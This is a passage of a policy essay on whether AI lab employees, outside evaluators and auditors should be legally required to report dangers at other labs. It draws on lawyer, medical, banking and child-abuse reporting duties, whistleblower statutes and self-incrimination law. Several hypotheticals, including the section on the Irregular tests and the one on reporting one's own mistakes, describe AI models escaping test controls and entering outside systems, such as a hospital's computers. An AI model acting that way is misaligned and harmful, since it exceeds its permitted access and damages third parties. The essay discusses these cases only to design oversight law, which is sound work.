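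The Illinois Supreme Court suspended Himmel from practice for a year. Forsberg had contacted the disciplinary commission herself, but the court held that a client's actions did not relieve her lawyer of his own duty to report. It also noted that Casey had gone on to take other clients' money. An AI lab employee who stays silent about dangers at a former employer might leave that company's users exposed to harm, although she would rarely know as much about a model as Himmel knew about the missing money.

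Rule 8.3 does not require a lawyer to reveal information that she must keep confidential for a client, which covers most of what she learns while representing that client. The Illinois rule in Himmel's case was stricter. It exempted only privileged information, and the court found that what his client told him about the theft was not privileged because they had discussed it in front of other people. An AI law could not copy the broader exception, because almost everything the tester knows about her former employer is confidential and she would have almost nothing left to report.

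California had no such duty until 2023, when its Supreme Court adopted one after a scandal over Thomas Girardi, a prominent lawyer who had stolen millions of dollars from clients. The duty applies to a lawyer who "knows of credible evidence" of certain serious misconduct. This wording would suit AI labs well, because it would cover an engineer who has read the log of an intrusion at another company, even if she can't be certain what happened, but not a guest who has only heard a rumour.

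### Health practitioners in Australia

Australia sets a lower standard of belief for its health practitioners. Under a national law that took effect in 2010, doctors, nurses, psychologists and other registered practitioners must notify the regulator if, in the course of their work, they form a reasonable belief that another practitioner has done one of four things:

- practised while intoxicated;
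- committed sexual misconduct in connection with their practice;
- put the public at risk of substantial harm because of an impairment;
- put the public at risk of harm through a significant departure from accepted professional standards.

The two practitioners need not share an employer. Under official guidelines, a reasonable belief requires more than suspicion and normally comes from direct knowledge or observation, so gossip does not create a duty. A practitioner who notifies the regulator in good faith is immune from civil and criminal liability. She has no duty to report if she reasonably believes that somebody has already notified the regulator, which reduces duplicate reports.

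*Mandatory Reports of Concerns about the Health, Performance and Conduct of Health Practitioners* (Bismark, Spittal and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 819 notifications from a 14-month period. About 62 per cent concerned departures from professional standards, the vaguest of the four categories. Fellow practitioners made 46 per cent of the reports whose source could be identified, and employers made another 46 per cent. The reporter and the subject belonged to the same profession in 80 per cent of the cases where both professions were known.

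The vague category may have been usable because a high share of reports concerned members of the reporter's own profession. A nurse who sees another nurse give a dangerous dose can compare it with her own training. AI engineers have no common training, so they could not make that comparison as easily.

Even in medicine, the rate of notifications varied fivefold between Australian states and territories. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in conduct, but its size suggests that practitioners also disagreed about when to report. The study counted reports, so it could not show how many practitioners had stayed silent.

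### Whether the law protects a report about somebody else

The tester could report her old lab voluntarily, but her new employer might not welcome it. The two companies may share an investor or a supplier, or her new managers may fear that the old lab will report them in return. Whether they can dismiss her depends on a detail of whistleblower laws that matters little when the danger is at the employee's own company.

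| Law | Whose conduct the report may concern | Does it stop the new employer from punishing the tester? |
|---|---|---|
| California, section 1107.1 (SB 53) | The developer that employs her | No |
| California, section 1102.5 | Probably anyone's | Yes, if she reports a breach of law |
| New York, Labor Law section 740 | The employer's | Probably not |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | The employer's | Probably not |
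| EU Directive 2019/1937 | Any organisation that she has worked for or dealt with through work | Yes, if she reports a breach of EU law in a field it covers |
| Britain, Public Interest Disclosure Act | Anyone's | Yes, if she reports to a suitable recipient |

SB 53, as reproduced by FindLaw, bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a covered employee who reports that "the frontier developer's activities" pose a catastrophic danger. This most naturally means that the developer barred from retaliating is the same one the report is about. On that reading, the tester loses this protection for reports about her old lab when she joins the new one, even though the danger is the same and she may understand it better than anyone still working there.

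SB 53 leaves section 1102.5 intact, and that section is broader in this respect. In *McVeigh v. Recology San Francisco* (2013), a supervisor at a waste company reported his suspicion that staff at its recycling centres were overstating the weight of bottles and cans and so paying customers larger refunds than they were due. The company argued that the section protected only reports of lawbreaking by the employer. The California Court of Appeal disagreed, because the statute refers to a violation of law without requiring that the employer commit it.

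McVeigh had reported his fellow workers, so the case does not directly settle what happens when an employee reports a competitor. But under the same reading, the statute would protect the tester if she told the Attorney General that her old lab had published a misleading summary. Section 1102.5 also bars a new employer from punishing her for a protected report she made in a previous job. The section would not protect an email to the other lab's safety team, which is neither a public agency nor part of her own company.

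The New York and Illinois laws protect employees more broadly than California's when they report dangers at their own lab, but both refer to an activity, policy or practice "of the employer". An engineer in New York who reports a competitor's dangerous model may therefore have less protection than an engineer in San Francisco who reports that a competitor filed paperwork late.

Article 5(2) of the EU Directive explicitly covers breaches at the organisation where a person works or has worked, and at any other organisation with which she is or was in contact through her work. This would include the tester's former employer, a partner in a joint test and a contractor's client. The article also covers breaches that have not yet happened but are very likely to. The Directive's preamble excludes "unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay", so the guests at the party would not qualify.

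The Directive also covers retaliation by the other organisation. It bans blacklisting across an industry and cancelling a contract for goods or services, among other reprisals, and it protects companies connected with the reporter through her work. If an evaluator's employee reported a lab to the authorities in Europe, the lab could not lawfully punish the evaluator by ending its contract.

British law goes further because it does not require contact through work. In *Hibbins v. Hesters Way Neighbourhood Project* (2008), a teacher at a charity told the police about a man wanted in connection with a rape. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the law could protect her, even though her employer had done nothing wrong. The statute also applies to dangers outside Britain, and it lets a worker report to the person responsible for the danger. A researcher at Google DeepMind in London could therefore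 warn a lab in San Francisco directly about a flaw in its model if she reasonably believed the warning was in the public interest.

California could copy the European wording by changing "the frontier developer's activities" to "a frontier developer's activities" and requiring that the employee has had contact with that developer through work. Without a change like this, a duty to report other labs would oblige employees to make reports that their employers could fire them for.

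### What evaluators and auditors must report

In AI, outside evaluators come closest to having a duty to report dangers at another organisation. They look for such dangers, and their contracts give them access to the company's models and records, so their evidence is usually first-hand.

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had shown members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI. Under the bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically review each lab and its models. They would have to report any "imminent enumerated risk" to the Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The Department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described the text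 as an early, private draft.

The phrase probably refers to the risks Anthropic (2026) listed in its *Advanced AI Framework*: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. Evaluators would know from the list what to look for, but they would still have to decide what "imminent" means. For example, a model might be three weeks from release, while an attacker would need another year to make a virus with its help.

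The deadline also has a gap. Suppose an evaluator discovers on 5 March that a model can escape its controls, but does not finish her assessment until 30 April. If the law starts the clock when the assessment ends, her organisation could wait until 3 May to report, 59 days after the discovery. A developer could delay the report by answering her questions slowly.

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would avoid that delay. It would require the largest developers to hire a licensed evaluator, which would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of determining that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The duty could arise during an assessment, and it would pass to subcontractors for the work they performed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to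 CNA.

The trigger in the FRONTIER Act is still quite subjective. The evaluator must first determine that the model fails to achieve "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation, which means that its expected benefits do not outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator may be well placed to judge whether a model can plan a cyberattack, but she has no special expertise in how much it will contribute to medicine. She has no duty to report until she reaches a conclusion. The old child abuse reporting law in *Landeros* had the same weakness.

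These duties fall on evaluation organisations rather than on the people who work for them. The FRONTIER Act comes closer to binding an individual by requiring the lead assessor to sign each regular report and certify that it leaves out no material information. A junior tester who disagreed with the lead assessor would have no duty to tell the government.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency, and assesses its internal controls.

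The auditor gives its report to the company, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the state. If the auditor found a problem on 5 March and delivered its report on 30 April, the state might not hear about it until 30 May, and the company could have blacked out the relevant passage to protect its cybersecurity. A danger that did not involve a breach of these rules might not appear in the report. Members of the public may report critical safety incidents to Illinois, and the audit rules don't exclude auditors, but the company may impose confidentiality requirements on auditors and restrict what they copy.

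California signed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, according to CIO Dive, and neither appears to require auditors to report dangers. SB 813 creates a system for the state to recognise expert organisations that assess AI risks, though developers do not have to use them. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that these organisations must send the state an annual report on their methods, funding and governance, but the report does not have to cover the dangers they find. The other law, AB 1405, is due to create a public register of AI auditors by 2029. It also includes a channel for people to report misconduct by auditors, according to a legislative summary on CalMatters, so the state might learn that an auditor had hidden a danger even if the auditor had no duty to disclose it.

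A good reason to require evaluators to report dangers is that labs choose and often pay them, so an evaluator that voluntarily reported a client might struggle to find another. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that companies may look for the least demanding evaluator, and suggests that the government could randomly assign highly rated evaluators to labs. A legal duty would also help, because all evaluators would have to report the same dangers and none could win business by promising silence.

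### The Irregular tests

The firm Irregular tests the security of AI models for the companies that develop them. In tests it ran in 2026, models from several companies reached outside computer systems. It is hard to say whether the danger arose at the labs, which had built the models, or at Irregular, which was running the tests.

Suppose an engineer at such a firm notices a model entering an outside system. Under Anthropic's draft, her employer would have to report only if it concluded that the model posed an imminent risk of a listed kind. It might instead decide that the model had simply followed its instructions into a system that the test should have blocked it from reaching. SB 53 would not protect the engineer if she told the Attorney General, because her employer is not a frontier developer. If the law used a fixed list of events, as in wording D, she could easily recognise this event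 as one of them.

If a mistake in the firm's own set-up had let the model out, the engineer would be reporting her own employer and perhaps herself. An evaluator in this position has a strong reason to describe the incident as minor. An AI law could protect evaluators who report their own honest mistakes, as European law protects air traffic controllers.

A security engineer at one of the labs would have less evidence. Suppose she learns that her company's model got out through a particular flaw, and knows that other labs used the same test environment. She could reasonably infer that their models might have got out too, but she would not have seen this happen or read a record of it. Requiring her to report the other labs would punish her for failing to draw a conclusion. If she told the state about the flaw at her own company, it could ask the other labs about it.

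Because it tests several companies, the evaluator may be the only organisation that can see the same failure happening repeatedly, while each lab might treat its own incident as an isolated mistake. If the law required both the lab and the evaluator to report, the state could also compare their accounts, which would be more useful than collecting dozens of duplicate reports from employees of the same company.

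### Objections to a wider duty

A lab has a commercial reason to report a competitor, particularly just before a release, and a duty to report would give it a respectable excuse. Lawyers can misuse their own duty to report in a similar way, and California forbids them to threaten disciplinary charges to gain an advantage in a civil dispute. An AI law could ban similar threats.

The body that receives a report should not reject it merely because the reporter had a selfish motive, since a true report is useful whoever benefits from it. Under British law, a worker who reports in bad faith keeps her protection, but a tribunal may reduce her compensation by up to 25 per cent. The EU Directive requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information. These rules would not deter a competitor from exaggerating a real problem. Legislators could reduce that risk by asking only for a short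 factual account, as under the safe harbour.

Trade secrets are a more serious difficulty. An employee can safely report a danger at her own lab to an official inside the company, because the company already owns the information. But if the tester reported her old lab to an official at her new one, she would be giving her employer a competitor's test results. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets does not cover this. Reports about another organisation should therefore go straight to the state, and the law should forbid employers from asking for copies. The reporter would then have no help from her company's lawyers, so the state office would have to advise her.

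Limiting the duty to first-hand knowledge would exclude most hearsay, but if the only witnesses at a lab are too frightened to report, a friend who has heard their account may be the state's best source. The law could let her report voluntarily and protect her if she believed the account on reasonable grounds. It should not punish her for keeping a witness's confidence, especially since the state could identify the witness from the details and the lab might do so later.

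Someone who reports another company may also worry that it will sue her for defamation. California law strongly protects statements that ask a public agency to act, but since 2021 this protection has not covered reports to law enforcement that the speaker knows are false or makes with reckless disregard for the truth. The EU Directive goes further and exempts anyone who meets its conditions from liability for defamation. A company could still sue to frighten her, so an AI law should let courts dismiss such cases early and make the company pay her legal costs.

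A wider duty might also discourage labs from cooperating on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily tested each other's models in 2025. They might not do so again if every researcher who saw a worrying answer had to report the other company to the government within 72 hours. This problem does not arise for evaluators with a legal right of access, because the lab cannot shut them out. For voluntary joint tests, legislators could limit the duty to actual intrusions and similar events, and leave the companies to publish their other findings as they did in 2025.

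## Penalties for silence and their effect on reporting

Legislators who require AI lab employees to report dangers must also choose a penalty for staying silent. A weak penalty may have no effect, while a severe one can frighten employees into reporting so much that officials overlook important warnings.

### Choosing a penalty

The mildest option is to leave enforcement to the employer, which can dismiss an employee who ignores a reporting policy. But the tester's managers would be unlikely to dismiss her for not reporting a result that they had left out themselves.

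In some professions, people who stay silent can lose the right to practise. James Himmel, the Illinois lawyer who did not report a colleague's theft, was suspended for a year. AI researchers need no licence, so the state has nothing to suspend. It could license people who test models for dangerous abilities, but it would first have to decide who was qualified. A narrower option is to bar people from signing a company's safety reports if they have hidden an incident, much as American courts can bar people who commit securities fraud from running public companies.

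A civil fine needs less proof than a criminal conviction and leaves no criminal record. But the employee's company could pay the fine, so the law would have to forbid that.

In 2014 Pennsylvania raised the maximum sentence for failing to report suspected child abuse to ten years in prison. Prosecutions are rare, but child welfare officials told ProPublica and NBC News that the threat of prosecution makes more professionals report. Prison is hard to justify for an AI tester who only stayed silent about an ambiguous result. A legislature could set a modest fine for that silence and reserve criminal penalties for people who destroy logs or lie to investigators.

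### How higher fines can make reports less useful

Banks must report transactions that they suspect of being money laundering, and regulators can fine them if they don't. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, used a mathematical model to show how such fines can backfire. The model has two players, a bank and the government, and follows a single transfer of money:

1. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it sees a signal that the transfer is either suspicious or normal. The signal is usually right but sometimes wrong.
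2. A bank that has monitored the transfer decides whether to report it.
3. The government sees only whether there is a report, and decides how hard to investigate.
4. If the government proves that the transfer was money laundering and the bank did not report it, the bank pays a fine. It pays nothing for reporting a legal transfer.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 transfers are money laundering and that the signal is right 80 per cent of the time. The bank will see a suspicious signal for 80 of the 100 criminal transfers and for 180 of the 900 legal ones. If it reports only these 260, about 31 per cent of its reports will concern real money laundering. If it reports all 1,000, the figure falls to 10 per cent, and the government cannot use the reports to decide which transfers to investigate.

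Whether the bank reports every transfer depends on the fine. Suppose that monitoring a transfer costs the bank $100, reporting it costs another $100, and the government uncovers 5 per cent of the money laundering that banks do not report. If the fine is below $31,500, the bank saves money by not monitoring at all. Between $31,500 and $74,000, it monitors transfers but reports only the suspicious ones. Above $74,000, it also reports transfers with a normal signal, which still have a 2.7 per cent chance of being money laundering. At $74,000, the expected fine for not reporting such a transfer is 0.027 × 0.05 × $74,000, or about $100, the same as the cost of reporting it.

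In this example, a government that divides its effort according to the model catches about 47 of the 100 criminal transfers when the bank reports selectively. When the bank reports everything, it pays to produce the reports, but the government catches fewer than 20, the same number as it would without any reports.

Takáts concludes that fines should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate more and a bank that fails to report will already be more likely to be caught. Legislators worried about an AI catastrophe might well do the opposite and choose the highest fine they could.

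The paper suggests lowering fines, suspending them for a period for banks that report well, or charging a fee for each report. Charging an AI tester a fee makes little sense, because she may already risk her career by reporting.

### When an employee would report

The same reasoning applies to the tester. Suppose that reporting a result would cost her $2,000 in lost time and strained relations at work, and that the state always finds out later if she kept quiet about a real danger. She saves money by reporting whenever:

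probability of danger × fine > cost of reporting

With a fine of $10,000, her cut-off is $2,000 ÷ $10,000, or 20 per cent. She reports any result she thinks has more than a 20 per cent chance of revealing a real danger. Doubling the fine to $20,000 halves the cut-off to 10 per cent.

An unclear trigger adds the risk that a court will fine her for not reporting a harmless result, because the judge thinks it looked dangerous. If the chance of this is 5 per cent, and *p* is the probability of danger, her expected fine for staying silent is:

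[*p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*)] × fine

This gives her a lower cut-off at every level of fine:

| Fine | Cut-off with a clear trigger | Cut-off with an unclear trigger |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 20% | 16% |
| $20,000 | 10% | 5% |
| $40,000 | 5% | 0% |

An employee who faced a $40,000 fine for silence under an unclear trigger would report every result, even one she was sure was harmless. But if judges were reluctant to punish anyone under an unclear trigger, she might report less, because she would have less to fear from staying silent even when the danger was real.

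Reporting may also cost an employee far more than $2,000. If she thinks a report has a 10 per cent chance of costing her a job worth $400,000, her expected cost is $40,000, and a $10,000 fine would not outweigh it even if she were certain to be fined for staying silent. Reliable protection against retaliation might therefore produce more reports than a larger fine.

People also report for reasons this calculation leaves out. The sociologist Kelley Fong told ProPublica that almost every professional she interviewed who had reported a parent said they wanted to help the family. Many AI safety researchers chose their work because they worry about the dangers of AI, so the threat of a fine may be less necessary for them than for a bank.

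### Evidence from banks

Since 1996, American banks have had to file suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the Treasury. According to Takáts, FinCEN's fines for failing to file rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. But prosecutions in which money laundering was the most serious charge peaked in 1999 and then fell.

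FinCEN itself complained of "defensive filing", warning in 2005 that banks were increasingly convinced they could avoid trouble by filing more reports, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

The figures fit the theory but do not prove it. Prosecutions began to fall before FinCEN imposed its first fine for failing to file, although other money laundering penalties were already rising. Prosecutors' priorities may also have changed after the September 2001 attacks.

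*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at Italian banks that the authorities had inspected and at banks that they had not. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially if the authorities then took action against the bank, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. An inspector can see how carefully a bank monitors its customers, whereas the fine in Takáts's model depends only on whether the bank missed a crime. An AI safety office might likewise get better reports by inspecting how a lab handles its staff's concerns than by fining employees who turn out to have been wrong not to report.

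### Evidence from child protection

Pennsylvania changed its child abuse law after a court convicted Jerry Sandusky, a university football coach, of molesting boys over 15 years. Several officials at the university had known of allegations against him. The state required more people to report, broadened its definition of abuse and increased the penalties for silence.

ProPublica and NBC News compared the five years before the changes took effect with the five years after. The number of children reported as possible victims of abuse or serious neglect rose by 72 per cent, to nearly 200,000. Caseworkers confirmed about 6,000 more victims but dismissed roughly nine in ten reports. Investigations of possible sexual abuse rose from 29,766 children to 42,366, yet the number of confirmed victims stayed at about 10,400.

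The state's child abuse hotline could not keep up with calls. Staff failed to answer 41,990 of them in 2015, or 22 per cent, according to a state audit quoted in Center for Health Journalism's *As states embrace mandatory reporting to curb child abuse, dissenters voice doubts* (2017). Haven Evans, who worked at the hotline that year, told ProPublica that many callers admitted they were reporting because of the heavier penalties.

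Her account is good evidence of defensive reporting, but the figures cannot show how much of the increase the penalties caused, because Pennsylvania changed several rules at once after a notorious scandal. Todd Stephens, a legislator who helped lead the reforms, considers them a success because of the 6,000 additional children.

Some American states require every adult to report suspected child abuse. *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) examined data on 204,414 children reported for physical abuse in 2013. It found that states with a universal duty did not have higher rates of confirmed abuse, and that reports in those states were less likely to be confirmed, particularly when they came from people who did not work with children. The states may have differed in other ways, but the result is a reason not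 to extend an AI reporting duty to a lab's accountants and recruiters.

A narrower duty did much better in Western Australia, which began requiring certain professionals to report suspected child sexual abuse in 2009. Mathews, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a new mandatory reporting law on reporting and identification*, found that these professionals' reports rose from an average of 662 a year to 2,448, and confirmed cases rose from 160 to 327. The share of reports that led to a confirmed case fell from 24 to 13 per cent, but this may be acceptable if it means finding 167 more abused children a year. The authorities at first investigated a smaller share of reports than before, but that share later recovered.

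Unlike Pennsylvania, Western Australia created a new duty, which covered one serious kind of harm. An AI law that required testers and security staff to report a few grave events would resemble the Australian law more closely. A duty to report any "unsafe practice" would be more like American duties to report child neglect, a broad category that people often confuse with poverty. Using national data from 2019, Child Trends found that mandatory reporting policies did not make reports of neglect more accurate.

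### What applies to AI labs

A few thousand specialists could overwhelm a small office with reports, even though they could not produce a million hotline calls. Suppose a law covers 5,000 employees, and the office has ten experts who each work 1,800 hours a year. If each report takes ten hours to check, the office can handle 1,800 a year, and it would fall behind if a little over a third of the employees each filed one report that year.

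Some of these reports would concern the same event, and the office could check them together. They could also contain much more information than a bank's reports do. In Takáts's model, reports lose their value because the bank cannot explain in a short form how suspicious each transfer looks. An AI employee could attach a log and say she thinks the danger is unlikely. The office could then deal with the most worrying reports first, if its staff understood them. Ganz and Koch note that California's Attorney General has announced plans to hire an AI expert, but a mandatory system would need considerably more experts.

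Legislators should also expect employees to respond differently to the same duty. Vallett (2024) examined 18 years of American data and found that new reporting laws affected how often school staff reported child abuse, but not how often police officers or social workers did. *Institutional Variation in Child Maltreatment Reporting* found that the share of pupils Michigan schools reported as possible victims ranged from almost none to more than half, and still varied widely after accounting for the pupils' level of risk. A state that received 50 reports from one AI lab and none from another could not conclude that the second lab was safer.

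### Staff who would rather not know

A penalty for silence can also keep employees from discovering dangers. In Takáts's model, a bank that does not monitor its customers can still be fined, so ignorance does not protect it. But many proposals for an AI reporting duty, including the fairest ones, would punish only employees who knew of a danger or a listed event. An engineer who traces an alert to its source might then have a duty to report, while a colleague who closes the alert without investigating would not.

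Staff might also write less down to avoid leaving evidence for a prosecutor. If two testers discuss a worrying result only by telephone, a colleague who investigates a similar result six months later will have no record of their conversation. Other employees might avoid talking to anyone who has a duty to report. Fong found similar behavior among poor mothers in Rhode Island and Connecticut, some of whom avoided asking for public assistance because they feared somebody would report them.

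Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, expect some AI company employees to withhold information even from reviewers the company has invited. Employees may fear retaliation, want to protect their pay or doubt that speaking will change anything. They may also have a legal reason, because a record showing that the company knew of a possible harm and did not respond can help prove negligence. The paper's evidence, mainly from research on auditing and workplace behaviour, makes such silence plausible at AI labs but does not show how common it would be under a reporting duty.

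American law offers a partial remedy. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court explained that courts can treat a person as knowing a fact if she believes it is very likely true and deliberately avoids confirming it. This would cover an engineer who strongly suspects an intrusion and refuses to open the log, but not a tester who simply decides not to run an optional test.

It is better to require the company to run important tests and keep important records, so that an employee cannot avoid a duty by failing to look. Companies may also respond by having lawyers run their investigations, since conversations with lawyers are often confidential. But the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that this confidentiality protects the conversation, not the underlying facts. An engineer who saw a model enter another company's system could still have to report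 it, even if she had told her employer's lawyer.

### How a duty can protect the reporter

A duty to report makes silence riskier, but it may also make speaking easier, because even loyal employees have to make a report that the law requires. Tomek Korbak says he lost his job over his communication with an outside evaluator. If the law had required that communication, OpenAI would have found it harder to call it a breach of trust.

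A fine for silence can protect a tester who reports her result, because she can tell her colleagues that she was following the law. Even a small fine may be enough. But this protection depends on a clear trigger. If it is uncertain whether she had to report the result, her manager can still say that she chose to.

Research on child protection gives this argument some support. In *Strengthening Mandatory Reporting of Child Sexual Abuse in Europe*, Mathews (2020) concludes that a duty in legislation protects reporters better than one in a workplace policy, and creates a social norm that professionals should report. But much of that protection comes from confidentiality and immunity from lawsuits, which a legislature could also give to people who report voluntarily. Mathews also identifies vague language as an obstacle to effective reporting.

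It is unknown whether a duty to report would change how AI companies treat their staff. A manager who resents a report can still give the employee who made it dull work or leave her out of meetings, and the motive will be hard to prove.

### Reporting one's own mistakes

An employee may have to report a danger she caused. For example, an engineer might set up a test environment incorrectly, allowing a model to escape and break into a hospital's computers. The Fifth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution bars the government from forcing people to be witnesses against themselves in a criminal case, so she might argue that the government cannot punish her for staying silent.

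The closest American precedent is *California v. Byers* (1971). California required any driver involved in an accident that damaged property to stop and give their name and address. Prosecutors charged Jonathan Byers with illegal overtaking and with failing to stop after the resulting accident. He argued that stopping would have helped incriminate him. The Supreme Court rejected his argument five to four. Four justices in the majority reasoned that the law applied to all drivers rather than to a group suspected of crime, and that a name and address did not amount to a confession. The fifth, Justice John Marshall Harlan, thought the risk of self-incrimination was real but that the state's need for the information outweighed it.

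The Court had reached the opposite result in *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), which concerned a law requiring professional gamblers to register and pay a tax. Gambling was illegal almost everywhere, so anyone who registered was admitting to a crime.

AI testing is legal, so a duty that covered all testers would look more like the one in *Byers*. But a useful incident report contains more than a name and address. If the law required an engineer to explain how she had set up a test, she would have a stronger claim to the privilege against self-incrimination. Her claim would still depend on a realistic risk of prosecution, and careless engineering is rarely a crime. American computer crime law mainly punishes intentional intrusions.

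Legislators could avoid most of the self-incrimination problem by promising not to use an employee's report, or any evidence it led to, in a criminal case against her. The Supreme Court held in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) that the government may compel testimony if it gives this kind of immunity. The government need not promise never to prosecute her, so prosecutors could still rely on logs they had obtained independently.

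The Fifth Amendment would not necessarily prevent a civil fine. In *United States v. Ward* (1980), an oil operator reported a spill, as federal law required, and the Coast Guard fined him $500. The law barred prosecutors from using his report in a criminal case, but the Supreme Court held that the fine was civil and that he could not invoke the Fifth Amendment against it. A state could therefore lawfully fine the engineer for the mistake she reported. This would be unwise, because other engineers would learn to keep quiet. For the same reason, European aviation law protects staff who report honest errors.

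European human rights law also restricts how a state can use compelled statements. Ernest Saunders was chief executive of Guinness when it took over another drinks company in 1986. Government inspectors investigating the takeover questioned him, and he could have gone to prison for refusing to answer. Prosecutors later used his answers to help convict him of fraud-related offences. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that this had made his trial unfair. Under the judgment, inspectors could still demand answers for regulatory purposes, and prosecutors could still use material that exists independently of a person's will, such as documents seized under a warrant. By analogy, prosecutors could use a model's logs against an engineer in London, but probably not an incriminating account that the law had forced her to write.

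The Court accepts narrower demands. In *O'Halloran and Francis v. United Kingdom* (2007), it allowed Britain to punish the registered keeper of a speeding car for refusing to say who had been driving, because the state had asked for one limited fact and people who own cars accept that they are subject to regulation. On this reasoning, requiring a short notice that a model had entered an outside system would be easier to defend than requiring a full account of who was to blame.

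### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people to speak, but the Minnesota ruling against the school principal suggests that the government can require people to hand over information.

An AI reporting law would be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge if it required employees to give their opinions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California law that required online businesses to write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful material and give them to the state on request. The court held that the law probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to give opinions about potential harm and to act as censors for the state.

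A report about a model's hacking abilities would not involve censorship, and California could argue that preventing mass casualties is a much stronger reason to compel speech. A court might still ask why the state needed an employee's opinion if it could demand the test results from her company.

The safest wording of the duty would require a tester to report facts, such as what she asked the model to do, how it responded and whether the published summary included the result. She could add her opinion of the danger, but the law should not punish her for leaving it out.
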